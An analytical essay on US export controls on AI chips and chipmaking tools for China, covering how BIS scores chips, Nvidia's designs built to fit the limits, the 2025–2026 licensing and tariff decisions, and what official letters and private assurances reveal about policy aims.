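BIS has changed its limits on finished AI chips more often than its limits on fabs, and it has both tightened and loosened them. Nvidia has several times designed a chip to fall just inside the current limit, and officials then had to either move the limit or allow the chip. Those choices are useful evidence of intent because a numerical limit is less open to interpretation than a speech.

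### How BIS scores a chip

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's newest AI chip when the controls began, the H100, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the TPP hardly depends on which speed the company quotes. The formula in the regulations has an extra factor of two, because BIS counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chipmakers count them as two.

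In October 2023, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. With a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could have joined several small chips, each under the limit, to do the work of one large one. Small chips with a lot of computing power have a high density, so the new measure covers them.

The October 2023 rule sorted data-centre chips bound for China into three groups:

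- BIS presumed denial for a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- An exporter could send a somewhat weaker chip after notifying BIS. This group covered a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.
- Anything weaker needed no licence on performance grounds.

The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4. Its TPP and density are both more than three times the upper limits. The later H200 uses the same processor with more and faster memory, so it scores the same. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and its density on the same area is 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points, or a little over 1%, below the 2,400 threshold,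 and its density is below the 3.2 that would also have put it in the middle group.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

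### Chips built to fit the limit

In October 2022, BIS controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and had links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, Nvidia's standard AI chip until then, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600, so BIS evidently chose both limits to cover it.

Link speed matters because companies train a large AI model on thousands of chips, each doing part of the calculation and exchanging results with the others. Chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. Large scientific and weapons simulations have the same problem. BIS was therefore targeting chips that work well in very large groups, and it did not restrict chips that were fast but had slow links. That choice fits the military-use aim and, if the lead is in the largest AI models, the widest-lead aim equally well.

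Nvidia responded within weeks by slowing the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the result in China as the A800. In 2023 it did the same to the H100 and called it the H800. Both kept their full computing score, and the slower links were a modest handicap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that made up for much of the lost speed. V3 rivalled the leading American models of the time.

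BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, and the A800 and H800 then faced a presumption of denial. It kept the score limit at 4,800 and set the density limit at 5.92, again just under the A100. Officials were thus treating the two chips as a gap in the rule, which they would hardly have done if they had meant to let Chinese firms have chips that powerful. As Estevez had promised, they also kept the limit at the A100's level, even though Nvidia's best chip was already three times as powerful. Of all the steps, this one best fits the aim of keeping the widest possible lead.

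Nvidia adapted by designing the H20 with a computing score 85% below the H100's. The company kept the fast links that BIS had stopped measuring and added faster memory, which BIS had never limited in a finished processor. In a December 2023 speech, shortly after the first reports of the H20, Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a control threshold in a way that enabled China "to do AI", she would "control it the very next day".

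BIS did not restrict H20 sales to China during the rest of the Biden administration, and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that Nvidia was on course to deliver more than a million of the chips that year. In December 2024 BIS barred sales of separate high-bandwidth memory to China, but it exempted memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

One explanation is that officials thought the H20 too weak to train frontier models, the use that Raimondo had ruled out in speaking to Reuters nine days after her warning. But chips also run trained models to answer users' questions. A chip doing this spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the H20 can match or beat the H100 at that work. An administration that wanted the widest possible lead in every use of AI would have had good reason to restrict the H20, so the government's inaction suggests a narrower goal, or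 a reluctance to fight Nvidia over one more chip.

### From a licence requirement to a 15% payment

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed. According to Nvidia, the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had given the same reason for its 2022 limits, and the letter fits the military-use aim. On the same day, however, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%.

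Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on unsold H20s. On 14 July, it announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences. The supercomputer risk had not visibly changed in three months, but Washington and Beijing had agreed a trade truce, under which China was to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that there was no "quid pro quo" linking chips to rare earths. In July, he called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in the talks, and Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in the trade deal along with the magnets.

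This is the strongest evidence for the bargaining aim, because two cabinet members described the trade openly. It is weaker evidence of why officials imposed the requirement in April, since they may have done so for security reasons and found a use for it in bargaining later. Members of Congress were attacking the concession, which gave Bessent a motive to present it as a clever bargain.

The government's terms changed again in August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell to China in April, a payment to the Treasury did not make it safer, and if it was harmless, Nvidia should not have had to pay.

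The payment also had legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not yet published a regulation to put the arrangement into force. Beijing was by then discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, so 15% of those sales would have been about $7.5 million.

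### A limit drawn around two chips

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200's computing score is almost seven times that of the H20. In July, Lutnick had defended sales of the H20 by calling it only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, but the H200 was just one generation behind the Blackwell chips that Nvidia was selling to American customers. Trump did not allow sales of Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

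The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026, in a final rule issued without inviting comment. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips that have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and that were already on sale in the United States. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau again seems to have set its limit with a particular product in mind, this time just high enough for the product to qualify.

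To qualify for this review, an applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers can get the chip without delay, and making it for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will check its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
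- A US laboratory with no stake in the sale will test a sample in the United States before export.

The conditions on supply concern American buyers more than the Chinese military. They resemble the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to let American customers buy advanced chips first, which Congress had dropped from the annual defence bill a few weeks earlier. The cap of half of domestic sales limits how much computing power Chinese firms can gain through these sales, but it is generous. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send one million to China.

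The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its conditions were meant, among other things, to keep China's advanced computing from overtaking that of the United States. This is a much less ambitious goal than the largest possible lead, which Sullivan wanted, because it would be met even if China were only slightly behind. But BIS did not revive the sliding scale in full. It limited the rule to products on sale by January 2026, so the ceiling does not rise when Nvidia releases a new generation. A policy of keeping China dependent on American chips would need a new rule every year or two to keep those chips attractive.

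It is hard to explain by any of the four aims why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. Under the rule, a Chinese firm can get a more favourable review for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in its data centre in Malaysia, which American officials would find easier to inspect. BIS may have written the rule just to carry out Trump's announcement, which concerned customers in China.

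### The 25% charge

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ship it directly to China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security offered the new review only for exports from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for shipments from elsewhere. An H200 for a Chinese customer therefore has to enter the United States first. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with technical limits that covered few chips besides the H200 and the MI325X. He exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff fell mainly on chips passing through to China.

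This gave the government a share of each sale without taxing an export. BIS also has a security reason for the detour, because an independent laboratory can check that a chip is no more powerful than the application claims. But BIS allows the laboratory to test a sample, and it could have accepted tests by an American laboratory working in Taiwan. The tariff explains the route much better than the testing requirement alone.

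The charge fits the revenue part of the bargaining aim, but the sums are small for a government. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. A 25% tariff on that would raise $600 million at most. An administration that cared mainly about the money would have pushed for much larger sales. It seems more likely that the charge helped Trump defend a sale he wanted to allow for other reasons.

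### What BIS approved and what arrived

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish the applications for AI chips. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales.

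BIS limited exports, approving about a quarter of what companies requested, but the details do not show that it sorted buyers by military ties. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026), a Turkish news agency's report on the records, counts 21 applications as of 11 May. Suppliers sought 948,950 chips for Alibaba, and BIS approved 75,000. It approved the full requests for Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four companies appear on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

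Those four account for 272,000 approved chips, or 31% of the total. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, calls that share "astonishing" and doubts that the Commerce Department did a serious security review. The department replied that its January rule had imposed significant new security requirements on applicants. Being on the Pentagon's list does not itself bar a company from receiving exports, and the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes, citing Bloomberg Law. Even so, an official whose strict aim was to prevent military use would have been wary of companies under suspicion, but BIS approved three of the four requests in full.

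BIS may also have rushed the approvals. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed them up (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Few of the chips reached Chinese data centres. McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but the committee's records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told the committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent received the first reported deliveries in August under case-by-case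 import permits from Beijing, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Unnamed people quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said that by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval. The Hong Kong figure does not fit easily with the $2.4 billion of sales in Nvidia's accounts, which would cover 80,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate is too high.

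Chinese companies also kept buying chips made to fit under the old limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. Nvidia sells the card for workstations, and the 2023 rule is more lenient towards chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that Nvidia could fill only about a tenth of the orders. The three firms evidently wanted the cards for AI. Three years earlier, Raimondo had promised to stop chips from being redesigned to fit under the limits.

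### The case for managed sales

Lutnick made the case most bluntly on CNBC in July 2025, when he said the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". The stack is the chips, programming tools and software that engineers use together to build AI. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, runs only on Nvidia chips, and AI engineers have written a great deal of code for it since 2007. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite or adapt much of its code and retrain its staff.

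If American chips disappear from China, Chinese engineers have to switch to Huawei's. As they improve Huawei's software, its chips become easier for other customers to adopt, first in China and later abroad. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, stressed this risk. Like critics of the 2022 controls, he argued that a ban would give a Chinese rival the home market and the revenue to compete with Nvidia worldwide. He judged success in AI partly by the share of the world that used American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Nvidia had indeed lost share, though Huang had an obvious interest in the argument.

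Kessler was more guarded and did not mention making Chinese buyers reliant on American chips. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology," he said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), adding that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The first remark contradicts Estevez's promise of a fixed floor. The second fits the dependence aim, but it also fits a wish for Nvidia to earn more and spend it on research. In the rule, BIS referred to American "technological superiority" and leadership in AI, so it presented the sales as a way of keeping a lead.

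### The case against

Critics say the H200 gives Chinese companies what they most lack, because Huawei had nothing as good for training models. A Chinese laboratory could make up for the H200's age by using more of the chips. That costs more in electricity and equipment, but leading Chinese companies can afford it. Senator Warren and other Democrats attacked the decision at once, and several Republicans who want a hard line on China agreed. In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be about seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. If he is right, Huawei could not replace Nvidia, and the United States did not need to sell the chips to stay ahead.

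The two sides disagree most about the effect of selling China an extra American chip. If Chinese buyers have enough suppliers to choose from, each H200 takes a sale from Huawei, as Lutnick and Sacks assumed. If Chinese fabs cannot make enough chips, Huawei sells everything it can produce anyway, and each H200 adds to China's total computing power. The evidence from 2026 supports the critics. Chinese chip designers were competing for SMIC's limited capacity, and buyers paid prices for H200s that they would not have paid if they had good substitutes. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne.

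The shortage of chips in China does not refute the argument about software, because engineers who use Nvidia chips will keep writing for CUDA however many Huawei chips there are. But this dependence takes years to build and requires buyers to trust the supply. The administration cut off the H20 in April 2025, restored it in July, and then said it had used the cutoff as a bargaining tool. That gave Chinese companies good reason to develop an alternative even while they bought American chips. The aim of keeping Chinese buyers dependent therefore conflicts with the aim of using chips to bargain, because each threat to withhold chips reduces buyers' trust.

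The scale of the approved sales is consistent with the aim of keeping China dependent on American chips. The licences cover 879,000 chips, more than the 600,000 leading processors that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026, and each licensed chip is more powerful than Huawei's. But BIS also capped the volume and put American buyers first, which suggests that it saw the sales as a risk as well as an opportunity. The aim of using chips to bargain with Beijing explains the January rule less well than it explains the reversal in July. Trump announced the H200 decision a few weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, and Reuters describes the arrangement as negotiated by the two governments. But Beijing then held most of the chips back, although a concession should have been something it wanted. Nvidia had wanted the sales, and Huang had lobbied for them for months.

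### The policy in December 2026

The January rule was still in force in early December 2026, but there was almost no trade under it. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s and left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, so the cause may have been Beijing's restrictions, pressure in Washington or both.

Pressure in Washington had risen sharply that month. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of helping China get restricted chips. They also suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump assured it that he was no security risk, and that the Commerce Department had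 restricted seven Asian firms. BIS meanwhile introduced its rule on remote access, and *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. A Chinese company could thus still apply to buy H200s but would find it harder to rent them abroad.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting China's access to advanced chips. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists several bills that legislators were pressing for. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track where their processors go.

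At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that national security had been "jeopardized". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren asking why the government had let Huang increase Nvidia's profits at the expense of security. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the controls. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, the official who had most openly defended selling to China, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

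## What do letters, briefings and private meetings with officials reveal?

The public first learned the terms of the April 2025 restriction on the H20 from a filing Nvidia made to investors six days after officials contacted the company. Outsiders often learn about the chip controls this way, from a company that decides how much to disclose. Officials also explain themselves in written answers, at conferences, to reporters who agree not to name them, and in private meetings. Few of these explanations commit the government to anything, and some reach only a handful of people.

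### Who hears what, and whether it binds

This table starts with the channels that have the most legal force.

| Channel | Who sees it | Does it bind? | How officials withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Everyone | Yes, everyone subject to the EAR | With another rule, though they can stop enforcing it at once |
| Is-informed letter | The recipient, and anyone the recipient tells | Yes, the recipient | With another letter, the same day |
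| Advisory opinion | The company that asked; BIS posts some | It interprets the rules for the facts submitted | By changing the rule or the interpretation |
| Preamble to a rule | Everyone | No, but lawyers use it to interpret the rule | They can contradict it later but not remove it |
| Written answers to common questions | Everyone | No | By editing a web page |
| Public briefing | Anyone who registers | No | By giving a different answer |
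| Conference speech | The audience, and readers of any transcript | No | By giving another speech |
| Advisory committee | The public in open sessions, members only in closed ones | No | By changing position at a later meeting |
| Anonymous press briefing | Reporters, then their readers | No | By denying it, since no name is attached |
| Private meeting | The people in the room | No | Without anyone outside knowing |

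A channel's legal force is a poor guide to how much it reveals about purpose. The binding part of a published rule consists mainly of thresholds and definitions, while BIS gives its reasons in the preamble, which is not binding but is better evidence of purpose. Several departments usually review the text, and it stays in the Federal Register after the officials who wrote it have left. But officials also write the preamble to defend the rule, so it tends to contain the most defensible reasons, which may not be the ones that persuaded the President.

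In 2025 the State Department declared that all agency efforts to control international trade were a "foreign affairs function", a category exempt from normal rulemaking procedure. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to ultimately decide whether the declaration holds. It probably changed little for chip controls, because the 2018 Act had already exempted BIS from most of that procedure.

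A company unsure how the rule applies can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an advisory opinion. Under its regulations, BIS gives formal classifications, advisory opinions and licensing decisions only in response to a written application with all the relevant facts, so an official's statement by telephone that a machine needs no licence is not a ruling. BIS posts advisory opinions on its website, together with speeches and charging letters, according to its *Freedom of Information Act Program*. These opinions show how officials interpret a definition but rarely explain why they chose it.

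The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches disclaimers to its written answers to common questions. Its *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* states that nothing on that page creates enforceable rights. Its older *FMS FAQs* (2021) states that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law".

The answers can still reveal what officials intended. The law firm Sidley (2022) reports that BIS had received more than 150 questions by its public briefing on 13 October 2022, and that it published its first answers on 28 October. One answer concerned the limits on US citizens who work with advanced Chinese fabs. BIS had applied these limits to anyone "facilitating" a shipment, without defining the word. It now explained that the word did not cover administrative staff who did not know that their tasks supported a violation. Until then, a cautious company might have kept its clerks as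 well as its engineers away from such fabs, and an observer who judged BIS's intentions by that caution would have thought the rule broader than officials intended.

Speeches and public briefings are weaker evidence, because an official can depart from them without legal consequences. Raimondo promised to control redesigned chips "the very next day," but the restriction on the H20 came sixteen months later, under a different administration. Remarks to advisory committees are similarly weak evidence. BIS appoints company engineers and trade specialists to these committees, which hold open sessions for the public and closed ones for sensitive matters. At an open session in November 2022, Kendler denied that BIS had acted for economic reasons. In closed sessions, members may hear more about technical problems with a draft, but they cannot repeat what they hear.

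Officials can be franker when reporters agree not to name them. On 6 October 2022, the day before BIS released its rule, senior officials told reporters that the unilateral controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join, and that American technology leadership could suffer. Kendler and Estevez later made milder versions of these points in public. The anonymous admission is much more believable than an anonymous boast would be, because it weakened the officials' own case.

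### Letters with the force of law

BIS sends companies several kinds of letter, but only the is-informed letter creates a licence requirement. The others include "supplier list" and "red flag" letters, according to a summary of BIS's July 2024 guidance by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2024). These letters identify a foreign party of concern to BIS, often one on no public list, and the recipient has to look into the concern before trading with that party. The guidance itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), contrasts this private approach with BIS's normal practice of naming such organisations on public lists.

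In an is-informed letter, BIS specifies which items, organisations or activities now need a licence, how to apply, and how it will review applications, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues New Guidance on Diversion Risk*. A company that ignores the letter faces the same penalties as one that breaks a published rule.

Officials value these letters for their speed, but a letter can stop one company from selling a product while a rival that received none can legally go on selling it. A lawyer named Fischer told Export Compliance Daily (2023) that BIS was sending more of them to get ahead of its own efforts to regulate emerging technologies. He complained that the items they covered were not on the public control list and that BIS was not treating companies equally.

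BIS needs a legal basis for each letter, which affects the reason it gives. Its main powers are in the end-use sections of the EAR, each covering a particular risk. For commercial chips bound for China, the obvious basis before October 2022 was the risk of military use. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) notes that BIS then wrote a similar power into section 744.23, which lets it act when goods might end up in a restricted fab or supercomputer. Since then BIS has been able to stop a shipment because of what a fab makes, without mentioning the military. The stated reason is therefore partly a legal formula, and it is weaker evidence of motive than which products and customers BIS chooses to restrict.

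Letters are also evidence of what a company knew. According to Fenwick, another law firm, Applied Materials received an is-informed letter in September 2020 requiring it to obtain licences for certain exports. SMIC was one of its most important customers, and BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments in 2021 and 2022 of ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) bases the case on the Entity List and does not mention the letter, but Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that BIS cited what the company did after the letter as evidence of evasion.

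Fenwick concludes that enforcement is more likely where officials have made their policy concerns clear, even if a company's conduct looks legally defensible. Companies therefore have reason to work out what officials want as well as what the rules require.

### The letters of 2022

The American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA told investors in late July 2022 that the government had extended its equipment restrictions to Chinese fabs working below 14 nanometres, up from a previous threshold of 10. BIS had published nothing, so for more than two months the companies' remarks were the main public evidence of a significant change in policy.

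Nvidia received the next letter. According to its filing of 31 August 2022, the government had told it on 26 August that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The requirement also applied to any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both computing performance and speed of links to other chips. Nvidia said about $400 million of expected sales that quarter were at risk. AMD said it had received new requirements covering its MI250 chip but did not expect a material effect on its business.

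Nvidia's filing did not give the thresholds as numbers, and outsiders could not tell whether smaller chip designers had also received letters. Nvidia warned that the requirement might delay the H100, because it did some of the development work in China. The next day it reported that the government would let it continue that work, support American customers of the A100 until March 2023 and ship orders through Hong Kong until September 2023. Evidently, officials either had not intended to disrupt an American product or had changed their minds within a week.

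In mid-September Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that BIS planned to turn the letters into regulations the following month, which it did. The October limits for chips used the same two measures that Nvidia had described in its filing, so an attentive reader could have predicted their form about five weeks early. The letters gave much less warning of the restrictions on US citizens or Chinese toolmakers.

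The letters were also a poor guide to the purpose of the restrictions. Nvidia reported that the government wanted to address the risk of military use in China and Russia. In a speech two weeks later, Sullivan called for the largest possible lead. The letter covered every customer in China, so it was compatible with both aims, and BIS would probably have needed to cite the military risk whichever aim it had.

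### TSMC and Hua Hong

In November 2024 Reuters reported that BIS had sent a letter to a foreign company, TSMC, ordering it to stop shipping certain chips to Chinese customers from 11 November. The order covered chips at 7 nanometres or below that powered AI processors. A few weeks earlier, TSMC had told the Commerce Department about the die found in Huawei's processor. The public account of the letter came from an unnamed person, as TSMC said little more publicly than that it followed the law. The letter contained the immediate problem while officials wrote the broader foundry rule, which BIS published two months later with a presumption that starts at 16/14 nanometres instead of 7.

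In April 2026 BIS took the same approach to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Two people told Freifeld of Reuters that the Commerce Department had sent letters telling at least a handful of equipment companies to halt some shipments. The recipients were believed to include Lam, Applied and KLA. The department was targeting two sites, Fab 6 in Shanghai and another apparently still under construction. Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business was preparing a 7-nanometre process at its Shanghai plant and planned to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

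The Hua Hong letters meant that exporters no longer had to judge what was happening inside these fabs, because BIS had already done so. The letters also show which fabs worried officials, while the general rule does not. The restrictions singled out sites that officials believed might make China's most sophisticated chips, which fits the policy of limiting advanced production regardless of who buys the chips.

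The timing of the letters is harder to interpret. Freifeld notes that they preceded a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May. If the administration wanted a calm summit, it had reason to wait, so sending the letters then suggests that officials took the 7-nanometre plan seriously. It may also have sent them to have something to trade at the summit. What later happened to the restrictions would help to decide between these readings, but Freifeld reports that letters under Trump have not always become regulations, which makes their fate hard to follow.

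### Forty days for design software

The clearest case of a temporary letter concerned chip design software. According to a Cadence filing, BIS told the company on 23 May 2025 that it needed a licence to supply such software and related technology if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. This was much wider than the December 2024 control, which depended on whether a Chinese fab would make the resulting advanced chip. The May requirement covered Chinese designers of simple chips, such as washing-machine controllers, as well as Huawei.

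On 28 May, after the press had reported on the letters, Synopsys's chief executive told analysts that his company had not received one. The letter arrived the next day, and Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts. His statement was accurate, but it was evidence only that Synopsys had not received a letter by the time he spoke.

On 2 July BIS told the software companies that it had rescinded the requirement with immediate effect, after forty days at Cadence and thirty-four at Synopsys. In May the Commerce Department had said only that it was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China. But Washington was then accusing Beijing of holding back rare-earth exports, and in late June Lutnick said the United States would take down its "countermeasures" once China delivered the rare earths. The dates in the companies' filings closely match those of the rare-earth dispute, and no official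 claimed that Chinese chip design had become less dangerous in that time.

BIS sent a similar letter about ethane, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics. Enterprise Products, an American pipeline company, told investors that BIS had required a licence for ethane shipments to China because of the risk of military use. BIS lifted that requirement on 2 July as well. Nobody had seriously argued that ethane was a military technology, so this case is good evidence that officials sometimes cite military use because the regulation requires it. It also supports the view that BIS sent the May 2025 letters to gain bargaining power. It doesn't show that BIS had the same motive for earlier or later letters, and bargaining doesn't easily explain the TSMC letter, which BIS turned into a lasting rule.

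### A press release that changed after publication

BIS announced in a press release on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO (2026). In the same release it announced guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the first version stated that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced that sentence with a milder one alerting industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

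The difference matters to a company in, say, Malaysia that is choosing between suppliers. Under the first wording, buying an Ascend processor would have been an offence in itself. BIS was more careful in the guidance document, reasoning that the chips' makers had probably used American software or equipment without the necessary licence, and that anyone who knowingly dealt in the products of a violation risked penalties. A buyer's liability would then depend on the chip's history and on what the buyer knew.

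The first version could be read as claiming BIS authority over every Ascend chip in the world. The second version suggests that lawyers or diplomats objected to that claim, although BIS did not explain the change. Both versions reflect the same interest in discouraging foreign buyers, which fits a policy of keeping Huawei from winning customers abroad better than a narrow concern with Chinese weapons. China's Commerce Ministry said the new wording did not change the nature of the measure.

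### What a private assurance is worth

Companies and investors often ask officials about policy directly, and they sometimes get good information. In early November 2022, according to a Bloomberg report that Sidley cites, Raimondo told chip companies that an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands could take up to nine months. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and new controls took effect in Japan that July and in the Netherlands that September. Her estimate was reasonable, and the companies that heard it could plan before anyone else.

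Other private contacts have been badly misleading. On 9 April 2025 NPR, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had dropped plans to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Nvidia says the government told it that same day that it would need a licence for the chip. The sources may have described a real decision that somebody then reversed.

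Officials who know of a pending rule usually cannot discuss it, partly because buyers would stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024 after press reports that controls were coming. An official may also know only what one office is doing. BIS has credited Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November 2026 rule on remote access, so a BIS employee might truthfully have told a visitor that colleagues had no such draft. And officials may want to calm markets. Shares in KLA, Lam and Applied fell by between 4% and 6% when Freifeld reported the Hua Hong letters, so a careless confirmation can cost shareholders billions of dollars.

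Companies also have unequal access to officials. Nvidia's chief executive can speak to the President, while a small exporter may have to rely on a law firm's newsletter. American securities rules restrict companies from giving material news to selected investors, but they do not cover an official who briefs selected companies. People who get a meeting usually want something from the government, and they choose which parts of the conversation to repeat.

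This example uses invented numbers to show how much an official's answer should change a careful listener's expectations. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that BIS will issue a new rule within six months, and an official tells it that none is planned. Suppose also that officials give that answer 80% of the time when no rule is coming, and 50% of the time when one is coming, because they do not know, may not say or want to reassure. The firm should then lower its estimate to about 38%.

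If there were 200 such conversations, with a rule on the way in 100 of them, the firm would hear the assurance in 50 of those 100 and in 80 of the 100 where no rule is coming. A rule would follow in 50 of the 130 conversations where the firm hears the assurance, or about 38%, so the firm should lower its estimate of the chance of a rule only from 50% to 38%.

If a second official independently gave the same answer, the estimate would fall further, to about 28%. But if both were repeating a line from their press office, the estimate would stay at 38%. The result depends most on how often officials give false assurances. If they did so only 10% of the time when a rule was coming, one assurance would lower the estimate to 11%.

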